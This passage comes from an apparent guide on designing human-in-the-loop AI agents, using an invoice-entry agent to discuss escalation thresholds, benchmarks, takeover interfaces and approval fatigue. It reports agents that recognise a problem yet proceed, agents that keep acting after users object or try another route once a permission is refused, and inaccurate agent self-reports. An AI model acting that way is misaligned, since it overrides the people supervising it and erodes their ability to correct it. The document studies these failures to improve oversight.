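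Suppose it costs 5 euros to review an invoice and 200 euros to sort out a wrong one. The threshold is 1 − 5/200, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 97.5% likely to be right. If the company can reliably undo the mistake for 20 euros, the threshold falls to 75%. Based on Gómez and Sánchez's figures, about one invoice in nine with an unfamiliar template would probably contain a mistake, which makes $p$ about 89%. Going ahead with such an invoice costs 22 euros on average in the first case, so the agent should ask. In the second case it costs 2.20 euros, so the agent should carry on.

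If the agent's estimate of $p$ is five points too high, it stops asking once the true chance reaches 92.5%, because its estimate is then 97.5%. Just above that point, it skips a 5-euro review and accepts an expected loss of almost 15 euros. When mistakes cost 20 euros, the same overconfidence lowers the effective threshold from 75% to 70% and wastes at most 1 euro per invoice on average. Reliable undo therefore makes an accurate estimate of $p$ less important. If the estimate were five points too low, it could never exceed 95%, so with the 97.5% threshold the agent would ask about every invoice.

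The rule also assumes that the person always answers correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops this assumption for a weak model that can pass its task to a stronger one. If the helper is right with probability $q$, the final threshold becomes $q - c_\ell/c_w$. With a clerk who gets 96% of invoices right, the threshold falls from 97.5% to 93.5%. A clerk who approves whatever the agent proposes is right as often as the agent, so $q = p$ and asking is never worth the money.

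### Confidence on unfamiliar formats

An operator can estimate $p$ from the agent's past work. If the agent entered 495 of its last 500 invoices correctly, $p$ is about 99% for similar invoices. But all 500 had amounts in the English format, so the agent may get nearly every German amount wrong while the operator's estimate is still 99%. Because the agent gets nearly all familiar invoices right, the rule matters most for unfamiliar ones, for which nobody has measured $p$.

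A model's estimate of its own accuracy can also fail to carry over from one kind of case to another. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to make yes-or-no predictions about real decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking, a lender approved a loan or readers judged a comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. In most runs, the researchers also gave it a hint with a measured accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without the hint.

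The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. An estimate could also be close on average but far off for particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its overall accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of comments. These are different tasks rather than old and new formats of one task, so the size of the error on a German invoice could be quite different.

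### The thresholds that models already use

The hints also let the researchers measure each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The last column below shows how serious a mistake would have to be to justify that threshold, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
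| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line. It means the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. In the invoice example, where a mistake costs as much as 40 reviews, GPT-5-mini would ask far too rarely, and Llama 3.3 would ask about most invoices no matter how safe they were. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicts the threshold, so an operator has to measure it again after changing models.

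Telling models how bad a mistake would be helps some of them decide when to escalate, particularly if they also reason before they answer. The researchers told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which means they should act only when they are more than 75% likely to be right, and counted how often their decisions followed this rule.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
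| No cost information, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning did better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The model then followed the rule almost perfectly, even on film recommendations, which were not part of its training. But a few lines of ordinary code could do the same arithmetic. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. At a cost ratio of four, it then made the right decision only 48% to 68% of the time. An agent that meets a new invoice format has the same problem, because nobody can supply the hint.

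These were single predictions with fixed, known penalties. An agent working through a web portal also has to notice during a task that it needs to ask something.

### HiL-Bench and questions that arise during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 programming and database tasks. The researchers took tasks that agents could already do and removed three to five necessary facts from each or made them vague. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague for help. This colleague is a language model that reveals a missing fact only when asked about it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

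Models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts at the start. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask for missing facts, they solved 4% to 24%. Most of the missing facts became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it saw just the instructions.

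The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 rarely asked and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more than six questions per database task, and about two thirds of them were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck or that the task was impossible, but submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder solves 79.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 solves 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%. Some older models also score higher there than in the paper (Opus 4.6 scores 38% instead of 24%), so part of the improvement may come from changes in the test. All these figures allow three attempts, but the invoice agent has only one chance to submit an invoice correctly.

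Trinh and colleagues also score the questions themselves. Precision is the share of questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of missing facts that the agent asks about. The score, Ask-F1, combines them:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that finds four of five missing facts with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The metric stops an agent from getting a high score by asking about everything, but it weighs needless questions more heavily than many companies would. Suppose two invoices in a batch need a person's attention. One agent asks ten questions and catches both, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. Another asks one question and catches one invoice, for an Ask-F1 of 67%. At 5 euros per question and 200 euros per missed invoice, the first agent costs the company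 50 euros and the second costs 205.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final bonus depended on the share of missing facts it found. Both its questions and its success rate improved on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved programming, and training on programming improved database tasks, so the model seems to have learned a general ability to notice missing information. Leaving aside the bonus, these rewards make a question worthwhile if it has at least a 25% chance of being relevant. That suits a company whose mistakes cost four times as much as a review. If mistakes cost 40 times as much, the penalty for an irrelevant question should be about 0.008 points.

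Most companies can't train their agent but can change its instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that said the agent "MUST ask" and banned it from inferring missing facts from existing code. These instructions raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but that of Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. Wording that worked for one product sometimes made another worse, so operators have to test instructions on their own agent.

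### Screen-operating agents that learn to ask

HiL-Bench agents work mostly with text, whereas Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Kairos*, trained a phone-operating agent to rate its confidence at every step. They first let a small model, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, attempt about 1,000 instructions in popular apps. At each step, GPT-4o chose its own action and scored the small model's action from 1 to 5. If the score was below 5, the program carried out GPT-4o's action instead, so the run could continue past the mistake. After checking these records, the researchers trained the small model to produce an action followed by a score. In use, it asks for help whenever the score is below 4.

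OS-Kairos completed 88.2% of the test tasks, compared with 14.3% for the original model and 55.9% for the original model with ordinary training on the same data. However, whenever OS-Kairos asked for help, the researchers filled in the correct action, so the 88.2% shows what the agent could achieve with a helper who always answers correctly, however often it asks. In a more informative trial with 50 instructions on real phones, the original model completed 26%, while OS-Kairos completed 70% with a person's help and 32% with GPT-4o's help, so most of the benefit depended on who answered.

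The confidence score also depends on the model used as the judge in training. When another model replaced GPT-4o in that role, the share of correct decisions about whether to ask fell from 87% to 58%. If the judge didn't flag pressing Save on the redesigned portal as a problem, the agent would learn to press it with full confidence.

A person can't tell from a low score what the problem is. The agent in *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts each screen into one of five types: normal, an anomaly such as a pop-up or lost connection, a sensitive action, missing information, or several reasonable choices. If the screen is not normal, the agent asks the person a question and uses the answer to choose its action, so the person does not have to operate the screen.

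The researchers labelled 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites, and split each training example in two. One half taught the model to identify the type of screen and write the question, and the other taught it to act on the answer. Existing agents identified the type correctly on 47% to 61% of test screens, and the smaller VeriOS agent did so on 80%. The larger VeriOS agent chose the right action on 69.0% of screens, compared with 54.0% for the best existing agent. It did so without losing accuracy on normal screens. (The paper also reports 73.8% after a further round of training, but its scores for the five types imply only about 70%.)

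The largest gain was on screens with missing information, where success rose from at most 21% to 71%. The percentages imply that the test included only 14 such screens, so the gain is from at most three screens to ten. The person's answer can also be as direct as "Click 'CLOSE'", which leaves the agent only to find the button. VeriOS still outperformed existing agents when the researchers left one type of abnormal screen out of its training, so it may also help with errors nobody anticipated. It would probably ask about the timeout after Submit, but it might not ask about the new Save button, which appears on a screen that looks normal.

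### Asking now or gathering more evidence

Shaikh treats the timing of a question as a problem of its own. The agent starts with a chance of success $\pi$ and updates its belief $B_t$ after each step:

$$\log\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \lambda(e_s).$$

Here $e_s$ is a sign of how the work is going, such as the model's uncertainty about its next word, and $\lambda(e_s)$ is the logarithm of that sign's frequency in successful runs divided by its frequency in failing runs. If the agent is 80% likely to succeed, the odds are 4 to 1. A sign that is half as common in successful runs as in failing ones reduces the odds to 2 to 1, a 67% chance of success.

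An agent that falls below the final threshold may do better to take another step before asking, because that step may settle the matter at little cost. In Shaikh's simulation, the threshold at the last step was 75%, but the best threshold at earlier steps was 2% to 8%. A simpler rule that ignored the value of later evidence handed over 62% of tasks at the first step, cost more and was less accurate.

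This gives the invoice agent a reason to run the quick checks, such as comparing the invoice with the purchase order, before calling anyone, as long as it has not yet pressed Submit.

More evidence does not help if it is misleading. In the simulation, Shaikh made as many as 30% of the failing cases look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the agent handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%. Shaikh concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer decision rule. The German amount is this kind of case, because the agent may be just as confident reading 1.25 from the page as reading the correct 1,250.

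In a small test on 257 programming tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% alone and 74.7% when it could hand over to a larger model partway through. The test used one fixed threshold, so it did not show whether the more elaborate timing is worthwhile in practice. As with LEASH, the smaller model handed tasks to another model, and interrupting a person has different drawbacks.

### Agents that recognise a problem and continue

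An agent can notice a problem without stopping. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks that an agent should question or refuse to finish as instructed. Some are ambiguous, some contradict themselves, and others look harmless until the agent opens a file. In one, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts and one deletes everything. Agents often chose a script by its name without reading either one.

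Across nine models from 2025 or earlier, agents showed an intention to press on regardless in 80.8% of tasks, and fully carried it out in 41.3%. The researchers refined the tasks to reliably provoke this behaviour, so it is much rarer in ordinary work. Telling the agents to consider safety and feasibility reduced the 80.8% to 65.2%, and telling them to reflect before each step reduced it to 61.4%. The effect was much larger for some models, and Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1% when it was told to reflect.

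Some of the agents had understood the problem. One wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then typed the insecure command. Another noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition would not fit on a 54-gigabyte disk but went ahead because the user had asked for it. Likewise, an invoice agent that writes that an amount of 1.25 euros seems odd may still submit the invoice unless something else stops it. The program could require the agent to state before each Submit whether it has any doubts, and block the button if it does.

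### The agent's judgment and fixed rules

A fixed rule, such as holding any invoice that does not match its purchase order, works however confident the agent is and gives the same result when the model changes. But it only covers problems that somebody thought of in advance. An agent's own judgment can cover cases that nobody thought of, such as a handwritten note on an invoice.

| Situation | Fixed rule | Agent's own judgment |
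|---|---|---|
| Amount 1.250,00 | Asks if it checks the punctuation or the purchase order | May not ask, since 1.25 is a valid amount |
| Timeout after Submit | Asks, because a retry could create a duplicate | May ask, or may check a list that is out of date and resend |
| Save that also submits | Asks if the form has changed, or after the first unexpected submission | Probably does not ask, since the button looks the same |
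| Note on the PDF saying "disputed, do not pay" | Misses it unless someone wrote a rule for it | May ask |

The evidence favours fixed rules that require the agent to ask about the actions that matter most. Models' thresholds for asking differ widely for no obvious reason, their confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar cases, and some continue after detecting a problem. The newest models' judgment on HiL-Bench is much more useful, but it should only add to the rules, so the agent can ask extra questions but cannot skip required ones.

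The operator can judge each rule, and the agent's own questions, by comparing the extra reviews they cause with the mistakes those reviews prevent. If a review costs 5 euros and a mistake costs 200, a rule pays for itself when at least one in 40 of its extra reviews prevents a mistake. If the company can undo the mistake for 20 euros, at least one in four must prevent one. A rule that holds every invoice with a new template might easily be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

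## Handing control to a person and back to the agent

A rule that holds an invoice for review is useful only if the reviewer notices the mistake and can correct it. Both depend on what the software shows the reviewer and how much control it offers.

### Approving, answering, watching and taking over

| Way of intervening | What the person does | On the redesigned portal |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Allows or refuses one step | Sees a request to press Save and probably allows it |
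| Answering a question | Supplies a fact or decision | Says whether the company still needs a stored draft |
| Watching and interrupting | Follows the run and stops it | May notice the unexpected submission, but only after the click |
| Taking over | Operates the session | Withdraws the invoice and finds out what Save does |

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that works in a browser on a remote computer, for tasks such as reconciling invoices. The agent asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment. It pauses when it needs information, and the user can follow its progress and stop it. If it gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the browser. The user can also ask for control and receive a link to the session.

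A takeover button may fail when someone needs it. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes could not take over because the interface froze or a login panel did not appear. Taking over worked better on a phone, where the reviewer solved a CAPTCHA and the agent then continued. Operators should therefore practise takeovers on the devices their staff use.

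Anthropic's browser agent relies more on plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the manual mode first shows the user which websites the agent will visit and what it intends to do. Once the user approves the plan, the agent works within it but still asks before sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. In the automatic mode, a safety check reviews each action and the agent asks only when necessary. A third mode skips all approvals. Some actions, including purchases and permanent deletions, are off limits in every mode. Approving a plan to "save these invoices as drafts" would not protect the company from the new Save button, because the plan is still sound even though the button has changed.

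According to Google's guide to computer use with Gemini, the model can mark an action as requiring confirmation, and the developer's program must then ask the user before carrying it out. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, lets the user edit the plan, interrupt the agent and operate its browser. It also asks for approval before actions that may be irreversible.

AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* lists approval and takeover as two separate patterns for involving a person. Amazon's AgentCore Browser offers a live video of the session, with controls for taking over the browser and releasing it. LlamaIndex's developer documentation describes a version in which one command pauses the automation so that a person can use the page, and another returns control to the agent.

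Products differ a lot in what the agent can see while a person has control. OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent took no screenshots during a takeover. For its successor, OpenAI promises that the model cannot see a username or password entered in the secure sign-in form, but its guide does not extend that promise to the rest of a takeover. By contrast, Bytebot's *Takeover Mode* describes an agent that operates a whole desktop, logs every click and key press, and takes a screenshot for each action so it can learn from what the person did. Bytebot warns users not to enter anything they don't want in the screenshots, and provides a separate tab for logging in, where it records nothing.

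An agent that sees nothing the clerk does won't know that the clerk has withdrawn an invoice, but recording everything may put a password or another supplier's bank details in the log. For the invoice agent, a sensible compromise is to leave the login unrecorded and record only the changes that the clerk makes to invoices.

### From the agent to the clerk

Suppose the agent has pressed the new Save button on the German invoice, and the program finds that the invoice was submitted instead of saved as a draft. The program should freeze the agent before contacting anyone. The freeze belongs in the program that carries out the agent's actions, because telling the model to wait is not enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of incidents, includes cases in which agents continued, or did more of the same, after users objected. An engineer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do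 It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The freeze also has to cover every route to the portal, including any direct programming interface.

Freezing the agent stops new actions but not requests it has already sent. If the agent has submitted an invoice, the portal may forward it to the accounts department while everyone is reading the screen. The clerk needs to know about these pending effects immediately, because they determine how much time there is to act.

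The program then writes a handover note. For the redesigned portal it might look like this:

| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | The agent stopped at 10:42 and cannot act in the portal until you return control. |
| What it did | It pressed Save once on invoice 4471, at 10:41. The portal now lists the invoice as submitted for 1.25 euros, and there is no draft. |
| What is probably wrong | The PDF shows 1.250,00 and the purchase order 1,250.00. The submitted amount is probably a thousand times too small. |
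| What is uncertain | Has the accounts department begun to process the invoice? Does Save always submit, or only on this form? |
| What is unfamiliar | The form has two tabs where it used to have one page. Screenshots from last week, before the click and after the click are attached. |
| Pending effects | The next payment run starts at 16:00 and may include this invoice. No other request is outstanding, and the agent has not started the remaining 19 invoices. |
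| Decisions needed | Should we withdraw the invoice or ask accounts to correct it? Does company policy still require a stored draft? |
| What to avoid | Do not test Save on a real invoice. |

The program should fill in the actions and pending effects from its own log and the portal's records, because an agent that mistakes a submission for a draft may repeat the mistake in its summary. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, points out that users currently have to rely on the agent's possibly inaccurate report or inspect its record of actions themselves. The model can add possible explanations and questions.

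The uncertainty needs its own line because it is easily lost in a handover. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an uncertain decision becomes an output with no sign of doubt, such as a completed field, and the next component relies on it too heavily. In the paper's tests, passing on a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model that received it. Those handovers were between models, so the size of the effect on a clerk is unknown, but a clerk who sees only "1.25" in an amount field also has little reason to suspect that the amount could be read another way. Showing the two possible amounts would be more useful than a confidence score of 70%, because the clerk would know what to check.

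*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records. The format represents a handover as a structured message that different programs can read, and stores a person's change to the agent's work with the reason for it. The specification is a draft from Brightbeam, a company that works on such systems. Two programs already pass its message-exchange tests, but those tests don't measure whether the format helps people make better decisions.

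Once the clerk has accepted the task, only the clerk should be able to act in the session. Otherwise the agent could submit a correction while the clerk is withdrawing the original, and the company would have two sets of changes to one invoice. The clerk then contacts the accounts department, withdraws the invoice and records the decision about drafts.

### From the clerk back to the agent

The agent's context still describes the portal as it was at 10:42. Before the agent acts, the program should reload the page, read the list of submitted invoices and add the clerk's changes to the agent's history. The agent should then state what it now sees and plans to do next, so that the program can compare this with the portal's records. Actions the agent planned before the takeover should not run. Even with a cautious design, the agent may not resume properly. OpenAI warned users of its retired agent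 that the agent might have to rebuild the run or ask them to take over again.

CowPilot, a browser extension for web tasks, handles part of this automatically. It records which elements the person uses after pausing the agent (Huq, Wang and colleagues, *COWPILOT*, 2025). Raw click records are noisy, so a language model translates them into the terms used for the agent's own actions, such as clicking a particular button. When the person presses Resume, the agent sees both its own earlier steps and the person's. The translation could be wrong, so for an invoice the portal's list is better evidence of what the clerk did.

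### How much a little help adds

Huq and colleagues measured the benefit of handing control back and forth on 27 WebArena tasks across five websites. Three of the researchers acted as users, who could pause the agent, take some steps themselves and let it continue.

| Who did the tasks | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
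| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, people took 15.2% of the steps and success almost doubled. They stepped in about 0.7 times per task, typically because the agent was repeating an invalid action or had clicked something obviously wrong. The agent took the last step to a correct result in just over half of the tasks, and people completed most of the others.

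The comparison with people working alone is less certain. The gap between 95% and 89% is only one or two of the 27 tasks, and the researchers knew the software and the tasks far better than an ordinary clerk would. People did worse with the weaker Llama model than they did alone, so an agent that needs help every few steps may cause mistakes as well as extra work.

A person's share of the steps also understates the time they spend. CowPilot shows each proposed action for up to five seconds and carries it out if the person does not object, so the person has to watch the whole run to catch a mistake. In a later study with the same software, the agent was active for 93 seconds per standard task and the person for 24, so someone who watched throughout spent almost two minutes on each task.

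### Four styles of stepping in

That later study is *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), also by Huq, Wang and colleagues. They asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with CowPilot, ten standard ones and ten of their own choice. The resulting 400 runs form a dataset called CowCorpus, with every step labelled as the agent's or the person's. (The paper's averages imply roughly 500 human steps in total, but its text reports 1,476, so the exact amount of help is unclear.)

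People stepped in for three main reasons. They corrected errors, such as a wrong click or an endless loop. They enforced preferences the agent had ignored or they had forgotten to mention, such as a brand of toothpaste. They also helped with parts of websites the agent could not operate, such as drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs. Some people stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, usually because it had failed at the same task before and a mistake might be impossible to undo.

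The researchers described each person's behaviour with four measures: how often the person stepped in, what share of the work they did, how late in the task they did it, and how often they gave control back. They then sorted the participants into four groups:

| Style | When the person steps in | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | The agent keeps it |
| Collaborative | Selectively and fairly early | It nearly always returns to the agent |
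| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | It passes back and forth |
| Takeover | Seldom, and late | The person usually finishes the task |

They used k-means clustering, which produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and four groups of 20 people are small. The styles are still a useful warning for an operator, because the same alert could lead one clerk to fix a field and return the invoice, and another to finish the whole batch by hand. If the company wants the agent to continue, the handover note should specify when the clerk can return control.

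Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the user would step in. They report that accuracy was 61 and 63 percentage points higher than for the same models without training. But people stepped in at only about one step in seven, so a program that always predicts "no" is right 85.3% of the time, the same accuracy as the best trained model. Unlike that program, the trained model found some of the moments when people did step in. Its F1 score for those moments, which works like Ask-F1, was 0.30, compared with 0.26 for asking at every step.

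The researchers built this prediction into an agent called PlowPilot, which asks for help only when the model predicts that the user will step in. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of CowPilot. Four had taken part in the first study and the other twelve had never used CowPilot, so the comparison is mostly between different people.

Higher ratings do not show that PlowPilot made fewer mistakes, because the questionnaire asked about effort, control, speed and whether the agent's behaviour matched the user's preferences, and the reported result contains no error rate. An agent that interrupts less often can feel faster and more helpful while letting more errors through. The model also learns when people did step in, which may differ from when they should have. If no clerk had ever noticed that Save submits the invoice, the agent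 would learn from the training data that nobody needs to look at that step.

### How well people supervise

People who supervise an agent may not notice when they stop paying attention. The 12 people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe lapses in their oversight afterwards but often did not recognise them at the time. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had never experienced a particular failure, but considered it plausible, expected it to be harder to notice than people who had experienced it did. Both studies suggest showing clerks examples of real failures before they start supervising.

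A better display can help people find errors faster without making them safer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking what a computer-use agent had done. The 12 participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but when they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These figures are rough because the study had so few participants. The results suggest that operators should measure whether clerks catch known mistakes, because clerks' confidence can be misleading.

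Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

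Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions could result from the fall in approvals alone. The reasons for interrupting suggest that many users are paying attention. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures exclude mistakes that users failed to notice.

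Watching also fails when an agent acts too fast for a person to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that more autonomous agents often returned control only after a consequential action had begun or finished. Even an attentive clerk watching the invoice agent cannot press Stop between the click on Save and the submission.

### What driving research adds

Researchers have studied takeovers in automated cars for much longer than in office software. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over about 2.7 seconds after the car signaled them to. They were slower if they had been using a handheld device, and faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

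Drivers may still drive badly for a while after taking the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation returned control. Measuring only the time until they first touched the wheel would have missed most of this period.

The driving numbers do not apply to office work. A car keeps moving while the driver works out what is happening, but an invoice agent can usually stop and wait, which gives a clerk minutes rather than seconds. The operator should therefore avoid handovers with a countdown unless a pending effect imposes a deadline.

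The delay between having the controls and understanding the situation probably does carry over. A clerk who has been answering emails can open the session and click Approve within seconds, without having read the PDF. The program could require the clerk to type the total from the PDF before the approval button works, which at least ensures that someone has looked at it. Practice may also help, as it did for drivers, and the company can use the fictitious supplier's invoices for training. Clerks who no longer enter invoices themselves are at a further disadvantage, because they may not see the redesigned portal until they have to take over from the agent.

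### Approval fatigue

When people receive many requests and nearly all are harmless, they start to approve them without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This alone does not prove that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe. Whether a high approval rate is a problem depends on how many requests should be refused. A clerk who rejects 3% of invoices could be catching every mistake if one invoice in 100 contains one, but catches at most 27% of them if one in nine does.

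In a test by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

An automatic classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6%. Anthropic now uses this classifier by default in place of most permission requests.

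This is a company's evidence for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. Most importantly for the invoice agent, a classifier that recognises destructive commands may not flag an invoice for 1.25 euros. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even so, the decline over a session is a serious warning for any company that relies on a clerk to check the 60th request as carefully as the first.

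Fatigue also leads people to switch off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without being asked each time, and in 31 the request did not show what the action would do to the files. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code the script contains.

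A request can be far more informative than this. Compare two versions of the same one:

- Click at position (812, 604)?
- Submit invoice 4471 to the accounts department for 1.25 euros? The purchase order says 1,250.00. You may not be able to withdraw it.

The second gives the clerk a reason to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that requests should show how easily someone could recover from the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most informative displays in current products accompany file edits and whole plans, but the far more common requests to run a single command usually show only the command.

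Asking less often, about larger decisions, may also make people more careful. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from preference, since a user can dislike a safe plan. Still, the finding supports asking a clerk to approve one list of twenty drafts, provided the list puts the mismatched amounts at the top. If all twenty rows look alike and there is a single Approve button, the clerk could approve them as reflexively as twenty separate requests.

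The operator can measure fatigue as Anthropic does, by occasionally adding a fictitious invoice with a known mistake to the clerk's queue. If the clerk catches nine of ten in the morning and four of ten in the afternoon, the queue is too long or the requests are too alike. The operator cannot detect this from approvals of real invoices. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish. An agent that learned from them to ask less often would gain freedom when the clerk was no longer checking its requests.

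### One clerk and many agents

Suppose each agent asks for help four times an hour and each request takes a clerk three minutes. One agent then uses 12 minutes of the clerk's hour, and five agents use all of it. The limit in practice is lower because requests arrive at irregular times. Under the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and random service times, the average wait before the clerk starts on a request is

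$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, m,$$

where $m$ is the average time per request and $\rho$ is the share of the clerk's time in use. With three agents, $\rho$ is 0.6 and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. With four agents it is 12 minutes. A company that adds a fourth agent gets a third more requests and nearly three times the wait.

A redesign makes this much worse because requests no longer arrive independently. If 20 agents use the same portal and the function of its Save button changes overnight, all 20 may ask for help at nine in the morning. At three minutes each, the last one waits 57 minutes, and the clerk answers the same question 20 times. The program should detect that the requests concern the same button, stop every agent before it presses Save, and show the clerk one incident. The answer about what Save does can then go to all the agents, but each invoice already sent still needs its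 own correction.

### When nobody answers

Some requests will arrive when the clerk is at lunch or has gone home. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if nobody responds, and state this in its request. CowPilot's five-second rule instead treats silence as consent. This is reasonable when a person is watching a web search, but it would let the invoice agent submit an invoice because the clerk had looked away.

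Pausing requires software that can wait for hours without losing its place. In one method available on Amazon's cloud services, the workflow stops, sends the reviewer's application a unique token, and continues only when the application returns the token with a decision. The link to the live browser can still expire during the wait. In LlamaIndex's example, it lasts five minutes, so a clerk who comes back from lunch needs a new one. By then, the portal may also have logged the agent out and discarded any unsaved text.

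If nobody answers a request for a decision, the record should show that. Shahid and colleagues require that a deliberate refusal to decide be distinguishable from silence, a timeout or a failure. A clerk who declines to judge an invoice has seen the problem, so someone else should decide, whereas an unanswered request may just need to go to a colleague.

Pausing is also not always the safest choice. In the handover note above, the payment run starts at 16:00 whether or not the agent is paused. The operator can decide in advance what the program should do in such cases. It might alert a second person at noon and the head of accounts at 15:00, then withdraw the invoice at 15:30 if someone has tested that withdrawal works and does little harm. Without a tested way to withdraw the invoice, the program can only send more alerts.

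A person may also take over and then stop responding. If a Bytebot user leaves the task page without releasing control, Bytebot keeps the task in takeover mode and the agent cannot continue. The safest response is to remind the person and then alert a colleague. Returning control automatically could let the agent act on an invoice that the clerk has only half corrected.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

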